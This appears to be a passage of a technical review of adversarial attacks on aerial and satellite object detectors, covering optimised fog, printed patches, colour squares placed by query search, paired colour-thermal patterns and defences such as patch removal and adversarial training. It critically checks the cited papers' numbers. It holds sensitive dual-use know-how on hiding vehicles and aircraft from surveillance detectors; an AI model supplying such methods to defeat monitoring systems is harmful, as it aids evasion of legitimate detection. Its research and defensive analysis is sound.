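new image = 0.6 × fog + 0.4 × original

FogFool attacks classifiers that name a whole scene, not detectors. It starts with random fog patterns at six scales, from broad banks to fine wisps, and adjusts them over 20 steps to mislead a network. Fog computed on three networks together and tested on five others changed the answer in 83.7% of cases on one image collection and 51.6% on the other. The same amount of unoptimised fog left most networks with over 90% of their normal accuracy, so the fog's thickness alone does not explain the result.

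The paper's settings suggest that its fog is not physically plausible, although the paper says it is. Each step changes a fog pixel by at most one level out of 255, and 48% of that change remains in the final image after the program mixes the fog with white and then with the original image. Over 20 steps, the optimisation can therefore shift an image pixel by only about 10 levels, the same limit as in the Threatening Patch Attack. The attack misleads the network mostly through a faint digital pattern inside a thick layer of ordinary fog. The fog may make that pattern more effective by reducing the scene's contrast to 40% of the original.

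No one can make real fog in such a shape, because the program smooths its pattern over less than a pixel (roughly 20 cm on the ground in one of the collections) and real fog drifts and mixes within seconds. Smoke could cover a site, but it would not hold a computed pattern either.

Zhuang and colleagues also discuss Adversarial Cloud, a 2023 attack on salient object detection, and criticise its clouds for visibly unnatural noise. Salient object detection marks the pixels that stand out from their surroundings, without drawing a box around each object and naming it. Neither attack shows that a computed cloud would hide an aircraft from an ordinary detector.

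In the closest work, Tang and colleagues attacked aerial object detectors with simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares. Zhuang and colleagues object that these effects look artificial because they have shapes such as circles and triangles. That criticism is fair for an attack on image files, but in a physical attack it is much easier to paint a dark triangle on a roof than to shape a cloud.

Mei and colleagues found that adding simulated rain, snow and fog to overhead images reduced detectors' accuracy less than random pixel noise did.

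### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who cannot see even the detector's outputs has to rely on transfer. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, tested this with the N (smallest), S and M sizes of YOLOv5 on HRSC2016, a collection of 1,061 colour images containing 2,976 ships.

Liu and colleagues' program randomly darkens, brightens, blurs or adds rain to the image while computing the patch, but only inside the ships' boxes. They argue that changing the background as well causes errors unrelated to the patch, which misguide the optimisation. The table shows the percentage of ships hidden from the detector in edited images.

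| Patch computed on | Tested on YOLOv5-M | Tested on YOLOv5-S | Tested on YOLOv5-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 54.1 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| YOLOv5-S | 34.5 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| YOLOv5-N | 31.3 | 41.9 | 58.0 |
| Random pixels | 7.1 | 10.5 | 7.6 |

The 49.9% for transfer from M to N may be a misprint, because the paper's text describes a gain that would give 39.7%. Even so, every transferred patch hid at least three times as many ships as random pixels did, so covering part of a ship doesn't explain the results.

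The local changes themselves helped much less consistently. They raised the success rate by 12.1 percentage points on M and 1.1 points on S, but lowered it by 0.8 points on N, compared with patches computed without them. Differences of about one point could easily come from the random starting pattern. The transfer test is also easy, since the three networks share a design and were trained on the same images. Liu and colleagues did not print the patch.

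Mei and colleagues compared transfer between much more varied detectors. They computed patterns on each of 20 detectors, placed them beneath or on the 1:400 model aircraft from the earlier experiments, and tested the photographs on all 20. For patterns beneath the aircraft, transfer depended heavily on the substitute. Without a pattern, the other 19 detectors had an average confidence of about 0.91. A pattern computed on YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5, reduced this to 0.10, while one from the older YOLOv2 reduced it only to 0.65.

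Mei and colleagues suggest that a weak detector like YOLOv2 is so easy to fool that the program learns little from it. This seems plausible, and an attacker could get around it by trying several open-source detectors before printing a pattern. The paper slightly overstates its best result in the text, which puts every detector below 0.208 under the YOLOv5n pattern. Its table gives 0.391 for YOLOv5m, which is still below the threshold of about 0.45 that the researchers consider usual.

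Patterns on the aircraft transferred much less well between detectors. The largest version of YOLOv5 had an average confidence of 0.909 on unmodified model aircraft, and between 0.784 and 0.896 when they carried patches computed on other detectors. Although this test, too, used only model aircraft, it suggests that an attacker who covers the aircraft may need to know the detector, while one who lays a large sheet underneath may not.

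### Learning from the detector's answers

An attacker who can see the detector's boxes and scores does not need a substitute. ColorFD, by Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, places four small squares of plain colour on each aircraft. It uses differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients:

1. The program creates a population of random designs. Each one gives the positions and colours of the squares on every aircraft in the image.
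2. It makes new designs by combining existing ones, with a pull towards the best design so far.
3. It submits an image with each new design to the detector, and adds up the highest remaining confidence score for each aircraft.
4. It replaces the old design if the new total is lower. Otherwise, it tries copying over only the squares that worked better on individual aircraft.

"FD" stands for finite difference. Before the search, the program can slide a coloured square across each aircraft and record how much the detector's confidence changes at each position. The search then places the squares only in the regions that these differences show to be sensitive.

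Guo and colleagues tested ColorFD on 100 DIOR images containing 407 aircraft. They compared it with Bbox-Att, an earlier attack that also relies on the detector's outputs, and with AP-PA (from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*) and BADEI, which both need the detector's parameters. The table gives the percentage of aircraft that each detector missed.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
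|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 7.1 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| Bbox-Att | Outputs | 43.5 | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| AP-PA | Parameters | 69.5 | 59.0 | 89.4 |
| BADEI | Parameters | 77.2 | 77.6 | 94.8 |
| ColorFD, anywhere in the box | Outputs | 71.5 | 70.8 | 95.1 |
| ColorFD, sensitive regions only | Outputs | 78.9 | 79.6 | 88.2 |

Four plain squares can match attacks that use the detector's parameters, which is impressive. However, the table does not show that knowing the parameters is useless, because ColorFD has an easier task. It finds a separate design for each aircraft in each picture, while AP-PA needs one pattern that works on many aircraft.

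The search also takes many queries. Guo and colleagues plot the number without stating it, but it can be roughly estimated from their settings. An image with four aircraft has 16 squares, and if each square needs two numbers for its position and three for its colour, a design has 80 numbers. The population size is three times a base quantity. If that quantity is the length of the design, as in the widely used SciPy software, there are 240 designs, and 100 rounds require about 24,000 queries. An attacker can easily run that many on their own computer, but 24,000 nearly identical pictures of one airfield would look odd to a company that sells detection as a service. A military detector would probably not accept queries from outsiders.

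To reduce the number of queries, the researchers combined the sensitive regions of 306 twin-engine jets into one map, in which the wings and the front of the fuselage were the most sensitive. Attacks that searched mainly within those areas hid 99.3% of the jets from Faster R-CNN. But the published percentages match whole numbers of aircraft out of 306, so the researchers apparently tested the map on the same jets they had used to make it. An attacker would also need queries to make the map.

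For the physical test, Guo and colleagues cut the squares from coloured paper and stuck them onto four metal model aircraft. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the colours and positions were slightly off. Four successes are not many, because an attack that works half the time would produce them about 6% of the time. The camera also stayed in one place, and the researchers say a different viewpoint or distance could weaken the effect. Against a drone, the attacker would have to predict the drone's view of the aircraft before sending the first query.

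### Which detectors resisted best

Mei and colleagues' benchmark offers the broadest comparison of detector designs, although it dates from 2023. They judged Swin Transformer, which compares different regions of the image with each other, the most resistant overall in edited images. YOLOv5 also did well, and YOLOv2 was the easiest to fool. But the order depends heavily on the attack. These were the three most resistant detectors when the attacker knew the parameters:

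| Attack | Most resistant | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | Swin Transformer | YOLOv5 | Cascade R-CNN |
| AP-PA, on the aircraft | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 |
| AP-PA, beside the aircraft | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN |
| CBA | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |

No detector was among the top five for all four attacks. Faster R-CNN resisted patterns placed beside the aircraft well, but the researchers describe it as comparatively easy to fool overall. An organisation choosing a detector from this table would have to guess which attack it will face.

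Larger networks were not reliably harder to attack. Dai's changes to the image file reduced mAP on DIOR to 2.8% for the medium YOLOv5 and 3.2% for the large one. Liu and colleagues' patch hid more ships from the smallest YOLOv5 than from the medium one, but it hid the fewest from the size in between.

Few studies have tested newer detectors. Dai attacked YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 because YOLOv6 to YOLOv8 were not yet widely used on overhead images, where they struggled with small objects and busy backgrounds. *CamoNet* includes RTMDet, from 2022. Guo and colleagues' 2026 tests still used updated versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, along with Faster R-CNN, from 2015. All three remained vulnerable, and Faster R-CNN was the easiest to fool, but these results are weak evidence about the detectors someone would choose today.

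## Does a second sensor protect the detector?

A second sensor helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one. A printed roof sheet appears as a plain rectangle in a thermal image, and warm pads under a cloth don't show in a colour image. But researchers have since designed patterns for colour and thermal cameras at once, and one team has filmed its patterns from drones. The remaining protection depends on how the defender combines the two images.

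### Ways to combine the images

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors that use colour and thermal images into four types. Early fusion merges the images, mid-fusion merges the features that a network extracts from them, and late fusion merges the predictions. The fourth type uses two separate detectors, one for the colour image and one for the thermal image.

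With separate detectors, it is easy to work out what an attacker has to do. Suppose an aircraft carries a colour camera, a thermal imager and a SAR, each with its own detector:

| The system reports an object if | Sensors to deceive to hide a truck | Sensors to deceive to fake a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor finds it | 3 | 1 |
| At least two find it | 2 | 2 |
| All three find it | 1 | 3 |

The first rule gives the best protection against hiding, but the operator then has to check the false alarms from all three sensors. The third rule makes hiding easier than it would be with a single sensor.

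A second sensor does not guarantee protection when a network merges the images internally, because the network learns how much to rely on each one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked a network that labels every pixel using colour and thermal images together. It remained vulnerable even when they altered the image from only one sensor. Their attack was digital and white-box, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an untouched thermal image will correct a deceptive colour one. *PAIF* (2023) describes a fusion method trained on attacked images so that merging them also removes the disturbance. It too was designed for labelling pixels, not for detecting objects.

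### Three sensors weighted by the weather

The year before their review, Chen and Chu (2023), in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, proposed a defence that needs no retraining. An aircraft examines the same area with all three sensors, and the system averages their results:

P = α · P(colour) + β · P(infrared) + γ · P(SAR)

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and depend on the weather. Rain and cloud lower the weights of the colour and infrared sensors, and warm weather raises the infrared weight. If P reaches 45%, a human operator checks the area.

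The test consisted of ten runs of a commercial war-game program and used no images or neural networks. It represented an attack by drawing each sensor's detection probability at random from a low range and adjusting it for the weather. The 45% column below gives the test's results, and the other columns come from applying different rules to the same published probabilities.

| Rule | Mean probability | Targets found, 45% threshold | Targets found, 50% threshold |
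|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 46.1% | 5 | 3 |
| Infrared only | 46.2% | 6 | 3 |
| SAR only | 50.9% | 8 | 6 |
| Weighted average | 48.1% | 9 | 3 |
| Highest of the three | 52.8% | 9 | 8 |

Chen and Chu conclude that the weighted average makes detection more robust. But it gave a lower mean probability than SAR alone. It found more targets because averaging pulls results towards the middle, which here happened to lie just above the 45% threshold. At a 50% threshold, SAR alone finds twice as many targets as the weighted average. Taking the highest of the three probabilities does as well as the weighted average at 45% and much better at 50%, and it needs no weather data. It would raise more false alarms, but this test can't be used to estimate how many because no run had an empty target area.

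The larger problem is that the program drew the three probabilities separately. This assumes that deceiving one sensor has no effect on the others, but an attack on several sensors is designed to deceive them together.

### One shape for two cameras

The first attacks on both cameras mostly relied on shape. A cut-out of white insulating material contrasts with a person's clothes in colour and with their body heat in infrared, so its outline appears in both images. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, searched for outlines using only the detectors' confidence scores. They judged each outline by its result on the detector it deceived less, so an outline had to deceive both to score well. In edited images, this method hid people from both detectors in 73.3% of cases. When they judged outlines by the sum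 of the two results instead, the rate fell to 50.8%.

In filmed tests, the patches hid a standing person from both cameras in 73.5% of frames at 4 m. On a vehicle, the success rate fell from 96.5% at 1 m to 83.5% at 5 m. Drones film from much farther away.

*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) describes a patch with a coloured pattern on the front and a cold layer behind it. When vehicles were filmed from up to 30 degrees to either side, the patch hid them from the thermal detector every time and from the colour detector 87.5% of the time. The coloured pattern may not have mattered much, because in edited images a single-colour patch succeeded in 90.0% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the full pattern.

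Both methods fit the shape to one target in one pair of images, which is a serious weakness for an attacker who can't predict the view. When another team tested them against the YOLOv5 detector on drone images of vehicles, the attacks succeeded in 41.6% and 28.2% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues put fusion to a harder test with clothing that combines printed colours and patches of metal film. They optimised it for views from all around the body. Across all four types of detector, it hid people in an average of 99.6% of digital tests and 71.0% of physical ones, so merging the images at an earlier or later stage did not solve the problem. But the people in these tests were seen from the ground, at close enough range for cells 2.5 cm wide to be useful.

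### Colours that warm up in the sun

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, make a printed pattern create its own heat pattern. Dark colours generally absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a colourful board warms unevenly in the sun. The difficulty is finding one set of colours that deceives both detectors, and the method does this in two stages:

1. The researchers photographed printed colour gradients with a colour camera and a thermal imager at the same time. They used the pairs to train a small three-layer network that predicts a pixel's infrared brightness from its red, green and blue values.
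2. A program pastes the pattern onto vehicles in colour images, and pastes the small network's prediction of its thermal appearance onto the same vehicles in the infrared images. It then changes the colours to lower the detection scores in both.

The small network is differentiable, so the infrared scores can guide the choice of colours too. In edited images from DroneVehicle, a collection of paired colour and infrared drone images, the pattern had success rates of 57.5% to 70.4% against four detectors, compared with 2.4% to 11.2% for random patches.

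Those rates seem to be averages of the results for the two images. On the researchers' own collection, MSDrone, the pattern hid 69.2% of vehicles from YOLOv5 in colour and 73.8% in infrared. The paper gives a combined rate of 71.5%, which is the average of the two, and the combined figures for YOLOv8 follow the same rule. But a vehicle hidden in one image may still be visible in the other, so the share hidden in both could be anywhere from 43.0% to 69.2%. A fusion system that reports anything found in either image would therefore find between 31% and 57% of the vehicles.

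Leaving out the small network reduced the success rates to 41.3% in colour and 20.7% in infrared. The drop in infrared supports the basic case for fusion, since a pattern designed without regard to heat works poorly in infrared. The drop in colour is odd, because a pattern that only has to work against one camera should do so at least as well as one that has to work against two. The version without the network may have differed in some other way.

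### Boards on car roofs

For the physical tests, Long and colleagues placed printed boards 1.2 m square on car roofs and filmed them with two models of drone that carry both cameras. This is the closest test yet to the situation that a fused aerial detector would face. They varied the angle, the scene and the distance, with example images from 10 to 80 m, and count the attack as working when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 0.5. The paper reports these working ranges for three patterns:

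| Pattern | Distance | Board width | Vehicle's heading relative to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–90 m | 90–150 cm | 0–50° |
| 2 | 10–100 m | 80–150 cm | 0–60° |
| 3 | 20–90 m | 90–150 cm | 0–50° |

The paper also says all three patterns worked from the front, side and rear, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on heading. It describes the physical evaluation as qualitative, and the table does not show how often a pattern succeeded within its range.

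The paper reports success rates only for a comparison with plain coloured boards, which it labels a real-world test. The optimised pattern achieved 71.5% in colour and 75.6% in infrared, while the blue, green, red, white and yellow boards achieved at most 5.5% in colour and 10.9% in infrared. Du and colleagues' films of printed roof sheets lacked this kind of control.

Both of the high figures also appear among the results for edited images, where 71.5% is the combined rate for YOLOv5 on MSDrone and 75.6% is the rate for the same detector and collection at a confidence threshold of 0.7. This may be a coincidence, but the paper does not report surface temperatures or how many cars or frames the comparison used. The drone tests are reasonable evidence that the pattern can hide a car from both cameras, but weak evidence that it does so three times out of four.

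### How hot does the board get?

The paper uses this formula for the temperature of a surface in sunlight:

T = (αG/εσ + Tₐ⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the fraction of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the power of sunlight per square metre, Tₐ is the air temperature in kelvin, and ε and σ are the emissivity and the constant from the radiation law. The formula assumes that a surface in the sun warms until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs.

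In 800 W/m² of sunlight and air at 293 K (20 °C), with an emissivity of 0.9, the black parts of the board (absorptivity 0.9) would reach 383 K (110 °C) and the white parts (absorptivity 0.2) would reach 320 K (47 °C).

Real boards stay much cooler than the formula predicts because air also cools them. The next table adds this heat loss, at 5 W/m² per degree in still air and 25 W/m² per degree in a breeze of about 5 m/s.

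| Conditions | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, no cooling by air (the paper's formula) | 110 °C | 47 °C | 63 °C |
| Sun, still air | 80 °C | 35 °C | 45 °C |
| Sun, breeze | 43 °C | 25 °C | 18 °C |
| Thick cloud (100 W/m²), breeze | 23 °C | 21 °C | 2 °C |
| Night | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 °C |

A thermal imager can easily detect a difference of 18 °C, so the attack is plausible on a sunny day. The mistake in the formula doesn't affect the pattern, because the small network learned from photographs, but it does affect the claim that some sunlight always gets through and makes the heat pattern visible in any weather. Under thick cloud and a breeze, only about 2 °C of contrast remains. Airflow over a moving car would weaken the pattern further.

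At night, the pattern disappears from the thermal image, and the board appears as a uniform rectangle on the roof. The thermal imager matters most then, because the colour camera captures very little. A second sensor therefore protects well against this attack after dark, unless the plain board confuses the detector by covering the roof. Long and colleagues don't report a night test.

Colour is also an imperfect guide to heating. About half of the sun's energy arrives as near-infrared light, which people can't see, so two inks that look identical may absorb quite different amounts of it. An attacker who changed printers would probably have to photograph new colour samples and retrain the small network.

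### Different materials instead of sunlight

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dependence on sunlight by using materials with different emissivities. Two materials can look equally dark in a colour image while one looks bright and the other dim in a thermal image. An attacker can therefore choose the colour pattern and the heat pattern more or less separately, which printed ink doesn't allow.

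The design is a disc or ellipse divided into rings and sectors like a dartboard, and each cell is filled with one of 26 materials. A cell can't change gradually from one material to another, so gradients are of little use. The researchers instead use an evolutionary search that starts with 60 random designs and combines the better ones over 80 generations. It favours designs that hide the vehicle, resemble the background and cover little area. Over time, it also gives more weight to the scenes where the current designs do worst, which raised the final success rate by about 15 percentage points.

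These are the success rates in per cent, with patches covering at most 30% of the vehicle's box:

| Test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle, *MEC-Patch* | 72.5 | 77.7 | 81.7 | 73.7 | 64.1 |
| DroneVehicle, random patch | 11.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Simulated scenes, *MEC-Patch* | 56.5 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Simulated scenes, shape-based patch | 21.4 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 19.4 |

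The simulated scenes include snow, desert and a city at night. The method clearly handles changes of scene better than the shape-based patch from Wei and colleagues.

Its advantage over *CDUPatch* on DroneVehicle is less certain. Huang and colleagues give the same figures for earlier attacks as the 2025 paper, down to the decimal, so they seem to have copied them instead of running the attacks on their own detectors. The separate results for colour and infrared images are another reason for some caution. In a test of the method's components on YOLOv5, the patch succeeded in 64.2% of cases in colour and 76.8% in infrared, so it can't have hidden more than 64.2% of vehicles in both.

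The paper reports no physical tests. It says small errors in cutting and coating would not undermine the attack, because the contrast between materials matters more than exact values. That is reasonable, but nobody has built the patch to test it.

### The missing reflections

The simulation also bases each cell's brightness on εσT⁴, the radiation that the cell emits, and leaves out the radiation that the cell reflects from its surroundings. Huang and colleagues argue that a vehicle is usually warmer than its surroundings, so its own emission dominates and the relative contrast between materials is preserved.

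Their argument is right about which material looks brighter, but not about how much brighter. A surface that emits less also reflects more, and this makes up part of the difference. For two materials at temperature T with surroundings at Tₛ, the real contrast is only a fraction of the contrast in the simulation:

real contrast / simulated contrast = 1 − (Tₛ/T)⁴

For a roof at 300 K, that comes to 52% under a clear sky at 250 K, 13% under low cloud at 290 K, and zero if the surroundings are as warm as the roof. Emission also doesn't always dominate, as with the shiny film in the earlier example.

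The simulation also gives every cell in a scene the same temperature, but in sunlight dark cells would become warmer than pale ones, as they do on a printed board. This could strengthen or weaken the intended pattern, depending on which materials are dark.

Even so, emissivity patterns can work on vehicles. Zhu, Liu and colleagues' 2024 metal-film stickers hid real cars from a thermal detector. On a clear night, such a pattern would still show up after one that depends on sunlight had vanished. The published success rates probably overstate the effect, especially in cloudy weather.

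### Separating the heat from the car

Most fused detectors expect an object to appear at the same place in both images. According to *LER-YOLO* (2026), a shift of a few pixels can separate a tiny target's traces in the two images. Zhu, Ming and colleagues exploit this reliance on alignment in an attack called CamoShift, described in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026).

The first part of CamoShift is a patch that imitates an ordinary texture, such as rust or dried mud. A small network predicts how the patch will look in infrared. The second part moves the vehicle in the infrared image. A program chooses how far to move it, with a limit of 12 to 48 pixels in each direction depending on the vehicle's size. It then erases the vehicle, fills the gap with plausible background and pastes the vehicle at the new position. The detector then has to match a car in the colour image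 with empty road in the infrared image.

The researchers tested this on two detectors designed for fusion, C2Former and COMO, as well as on YOLOv8. They count a success only if the detector finds nothing at either the original or the shifted position. This is a sensible rule, because an operator would still notice a box drawn slightly to one side. These are the success rates on DroneVehicle, in per cent:

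| Attack | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 4.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| *CDUPatch* | 51.6 | 56.6 | 54.5 |
| CamoShift | 78.4 | 87.0 | 64.2 |

The table also gives a second team's results for *CDUPatch*. The patch hid more than half of the vehicles from both fusion detectors, so merging the images doesn't stop it. On three other collections, its success rate against those detectors was lower, between 24.3% and 49.8%.

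Adding the shift to the camouflaged patch raised the success rate against COMO from 44.2% to 60.2%. The researchers did not test the shift without a patch, so the effect of the shift alone is unclear.

CamoShift is a digital attack that assumes an unusually capable attacker. Nothing placed on a car can move its heat signature sideways by a dozen pixels, so the attacker must edit the infrared file. An attacker who can erase the car from that file has no obvious reason to paste it back, except to make the change less suspicious to a person comparing the images.

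The experiment is more useful as a warning about ordinary errors. Zhu and colleagues compare the shift to the mismatch that appears when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. If a drone's two cameras take their images a twentieth of a second apart, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 75 cm between them. That is 11 pixels in the earlier example of a thermal imager at 60 m. A fused detector could therefore miss a moving car without any attack, while two separate detectors would each have a fair chance of finding it.

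### Colour and radar together

No published study appears to have physically tested one attack against both a colour camera and SAR. In 2023, Hu and Shi listed attacks on visible-light and radar detectors, and on all three kinds of sensor, as future work, but later research on several sensors has covered only colour and infrared.

A colour camera combined with radar is harder to attack because ink has almost no effect on a radar echo, whereas a coloured board can warm up in the sun and so also change an infrared image. The attacker would probably need two separate changes, such as a printed sheet for the camera and some way of weakening the vehicle's echoes for the radar.

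It is difficult for the defender to get optical and radar images of the same scene. The satellites usually pass over a site at different times, and a truck may leave between passes. Even if one aircraft carries both sensors, a moving truck appears in the wrong place in the radar image, about 100 m off in the earlier example. The defender would have to allow for that shift before treating an empty spot in the radar image as evidence that the camera was wrong.

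## Which defences have been tested, and do they hold?

Several defences work well against patches designed without knowledge of the defence, but lose much of their effect when the attacker takes them into account. The most convincing results on aerial imagery come from a 2026 method that trains a car detector to cope with patches on roofs. Researchers have tested most other defences for detectors on people photographed at ground level, and most radar defences on classifiers.

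### Finding the patch and removing it

A defender can look for the patch, paint over it and pass the repaired image to the detector. This leaves the detector unchanged, so it is easy to add to an existing system. Some methods use a second network trained on example patches. *PAD* (2024) needs no examples. It looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and react differently to image compression.

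Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They made 94,000 images by pasting 94 patches, generated with 13 attack methods, into ground-level photographs. The table shows the AP (%) for people with six of the defences, and how each defence performed against patches designed to get past it.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP | Lowest AP | Against defence-aware patches |
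|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | Shapes like known patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Fails easily |
| NAPGuard | Objects like known patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | Loses accuracy |
| PAD | Areas unlike their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | Mostly holds |
| NutNet | Areas unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | Loses accuracy |
| DIFFender | Areas unlike clean images, using a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | Holds better than NutNet |
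| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Fails if the patch is smooth |

NAPGuard located the patches far more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet, which was only average at this, let the fewest attacks through. One likely reason is that painting over a patch does not restore what it covered. Larger patches were easier to find, yet the defences protected people less well against them. PAD did worse on photographs of printed patches than on edited images because it mistook people for patches and painted over them. A developer who measures only how well a defence finds patches could therefore choose the wrong one.

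This problem is probably worse in overhead images. In the earlier satellite example, a roof panel covers 16 of a car's 90 pixels. A mask one pixel too wide on every side would cover 36 of the car's pixels and span its full width.

PAD is also much slower than NutNet, taking about 30 seconds per image compared with 71 milliseconds. A satellite scene 10 km square with 30 cm pixels contains about 6,400 tiles of the size that Zheng and colleagues used, so on the same hardware PAD would need more than two days to process it and NutNet less than eight minutes.

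The defences did little against patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the defences' training data. Retraining three of them on the new collection raised AP by about 15 percentage points on average. Even after retraining, a defence may not recognise a new type of patch. On one type left out of the retraining, the defence SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3%, but another, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

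### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence-aware attacker optimises the attack to lower the detector's score and evade the defence at the same time. LGS is easy to evade because it looks for abrupt changes between pixels, which a penalty on total variation removes. Most designers of printed aerial patches already use that penalty to help the camera capture the pattern, so their patches might get past LGS even if they weren't designed to.

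PAD and DIFFender held up better, PAD because its large segmentation network makes useful gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender because its random choices disrupt the attacker's optimisation. An attacker may be able to avoid both obstacles with a search that needs no gradients, like the one used to place coloured squares on model aircraft.

Two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, have a sounder basis, because an attacker who suppresses the properties they detect also weakens the patch. Jedi detects unusually complex image areas, and Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network. However, neither performed very well even without this suppression: average AP was 58.9% with Jedi and 56.7% with Zmask.

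### A patch can give the vehicle away

If the patch itself is easy to find, the defender may not need to recover the vehicle underneath. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten existing patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. Its F1 score was 0.999 on 1,029 test images. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

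That detector had trained on the same ten patches, so Van Etten set up a harder test. He computed 24 new patches to attack a model that detects buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, and trained a patch detector on only ten of them. All 24 were digital, and 22 were partly transparent to make them less conspicuous.

The patches reduced the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector found them with an average F1 of 0.68. For 20 of the 24 designs, at least one of the two detectors scored at least as high as the vehicle detector had without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

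The patch detector averaged 0.73 on 12 of the 14 patches it had not been trained on, almost the same as its 0.75 on the ten it had. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on the other two, which were black and white and cut the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suggests that it did poorly on these two because the training patches were coloured. But two of the training patches have "gray" in their names, and the detector found those easily, so colour may not be the whole explanation.

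Most of these patches are poor camouflage against a defender who runs both detectors. An attacker could still optimise a patch against both detectors together, which Van Etten did not try, or scatter cheap printed sheets over empty ground to waste the operator's time.

*Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) reports patches for aircraft that are much less noticeable than those from an earlier method and about as effective. However, it measures how visible the colours are to people, so a patch detector might still find the patches.

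### Training the detector on patched cars

The defender can also train the detector to recognise vehicles despite a patch. Adversarial training does this by computing new attacks throughout the training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner step finds the change δ that most increases the error L on image x, whose correct output is y. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error. Training this way is slow because every inner step is an attack, and it often makes the network less accurate on clean images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite one such method in which the detector lost 36% of its clean mAP. Their own attempts at this training with a few hundred images were unstable.

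ARMOR uses patches of random pixels instead of computed ones, and places one in the middle of each car's box. The training has three phases:

1. The program fine-tunes an existing car detector on labelled images from the site.
2. It blackens everything outside the cars' boxes, so that the detector has to learn from the cars themselves.
3. It mixes the blackened images with the originals. Without this phase, the detector reports many false cars, probably because it has learned that anything not black is a car.

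The tests follow the roof-sheet attack by Du and colleagues. For the street, Wang and colleagues had 780 training images and 63 test images from a fixed camera. They computed one patch on the original detector, which the attacker can download (the transfer attack), and another on the ARMOR-trained detector (the defence-aware attack). The table gives the detectors' average confidence for the cars; the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The fine-tuned detector was trained on images of the same site with simulated weather, and its defence-aware patch was computed on that detector.

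| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, edited, transfer | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, edited, defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed, transfer | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone over car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone over car park, edited, transfer | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone over car park, edited, defence-aware | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
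| Fast toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fast toy cars, printed, transfer | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR clearly makes the detector more confident about patched cars. On the street, three other defences (PAD, image compression and randomised smoothing, which combines results from many noisy copies of an image) left confidence at 0.48 or less under the transfer attack and 0.30 or less under the stronger one. Their test was also easier than ARMOR's, because the stronger patch targeted only the underlying fine-tuned detector, not the defences themselves. In one example, PAD masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car under the mask.

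Under the defence-aware attack, random patches raised the confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and blackening the background then raised it to 0.59.

However, the gap between ARMOR and ordinary fine-tuning almost disappears in AP, which was 97% for ARMOR and 95% for the fine-tuned detector under the defence-aware attack. The fine-tuned detector gave the patched cars low confidence scores, but it ranked nearly all of them above its false detections. An operator at this site could therefore have recovered most of the cars by lowering the confidence threshold. Doing so elsewhere might produce far more false alarms, since the detector was trained on this same street. Without simulated weather, the fine-tuned detector's AP was only 27%.

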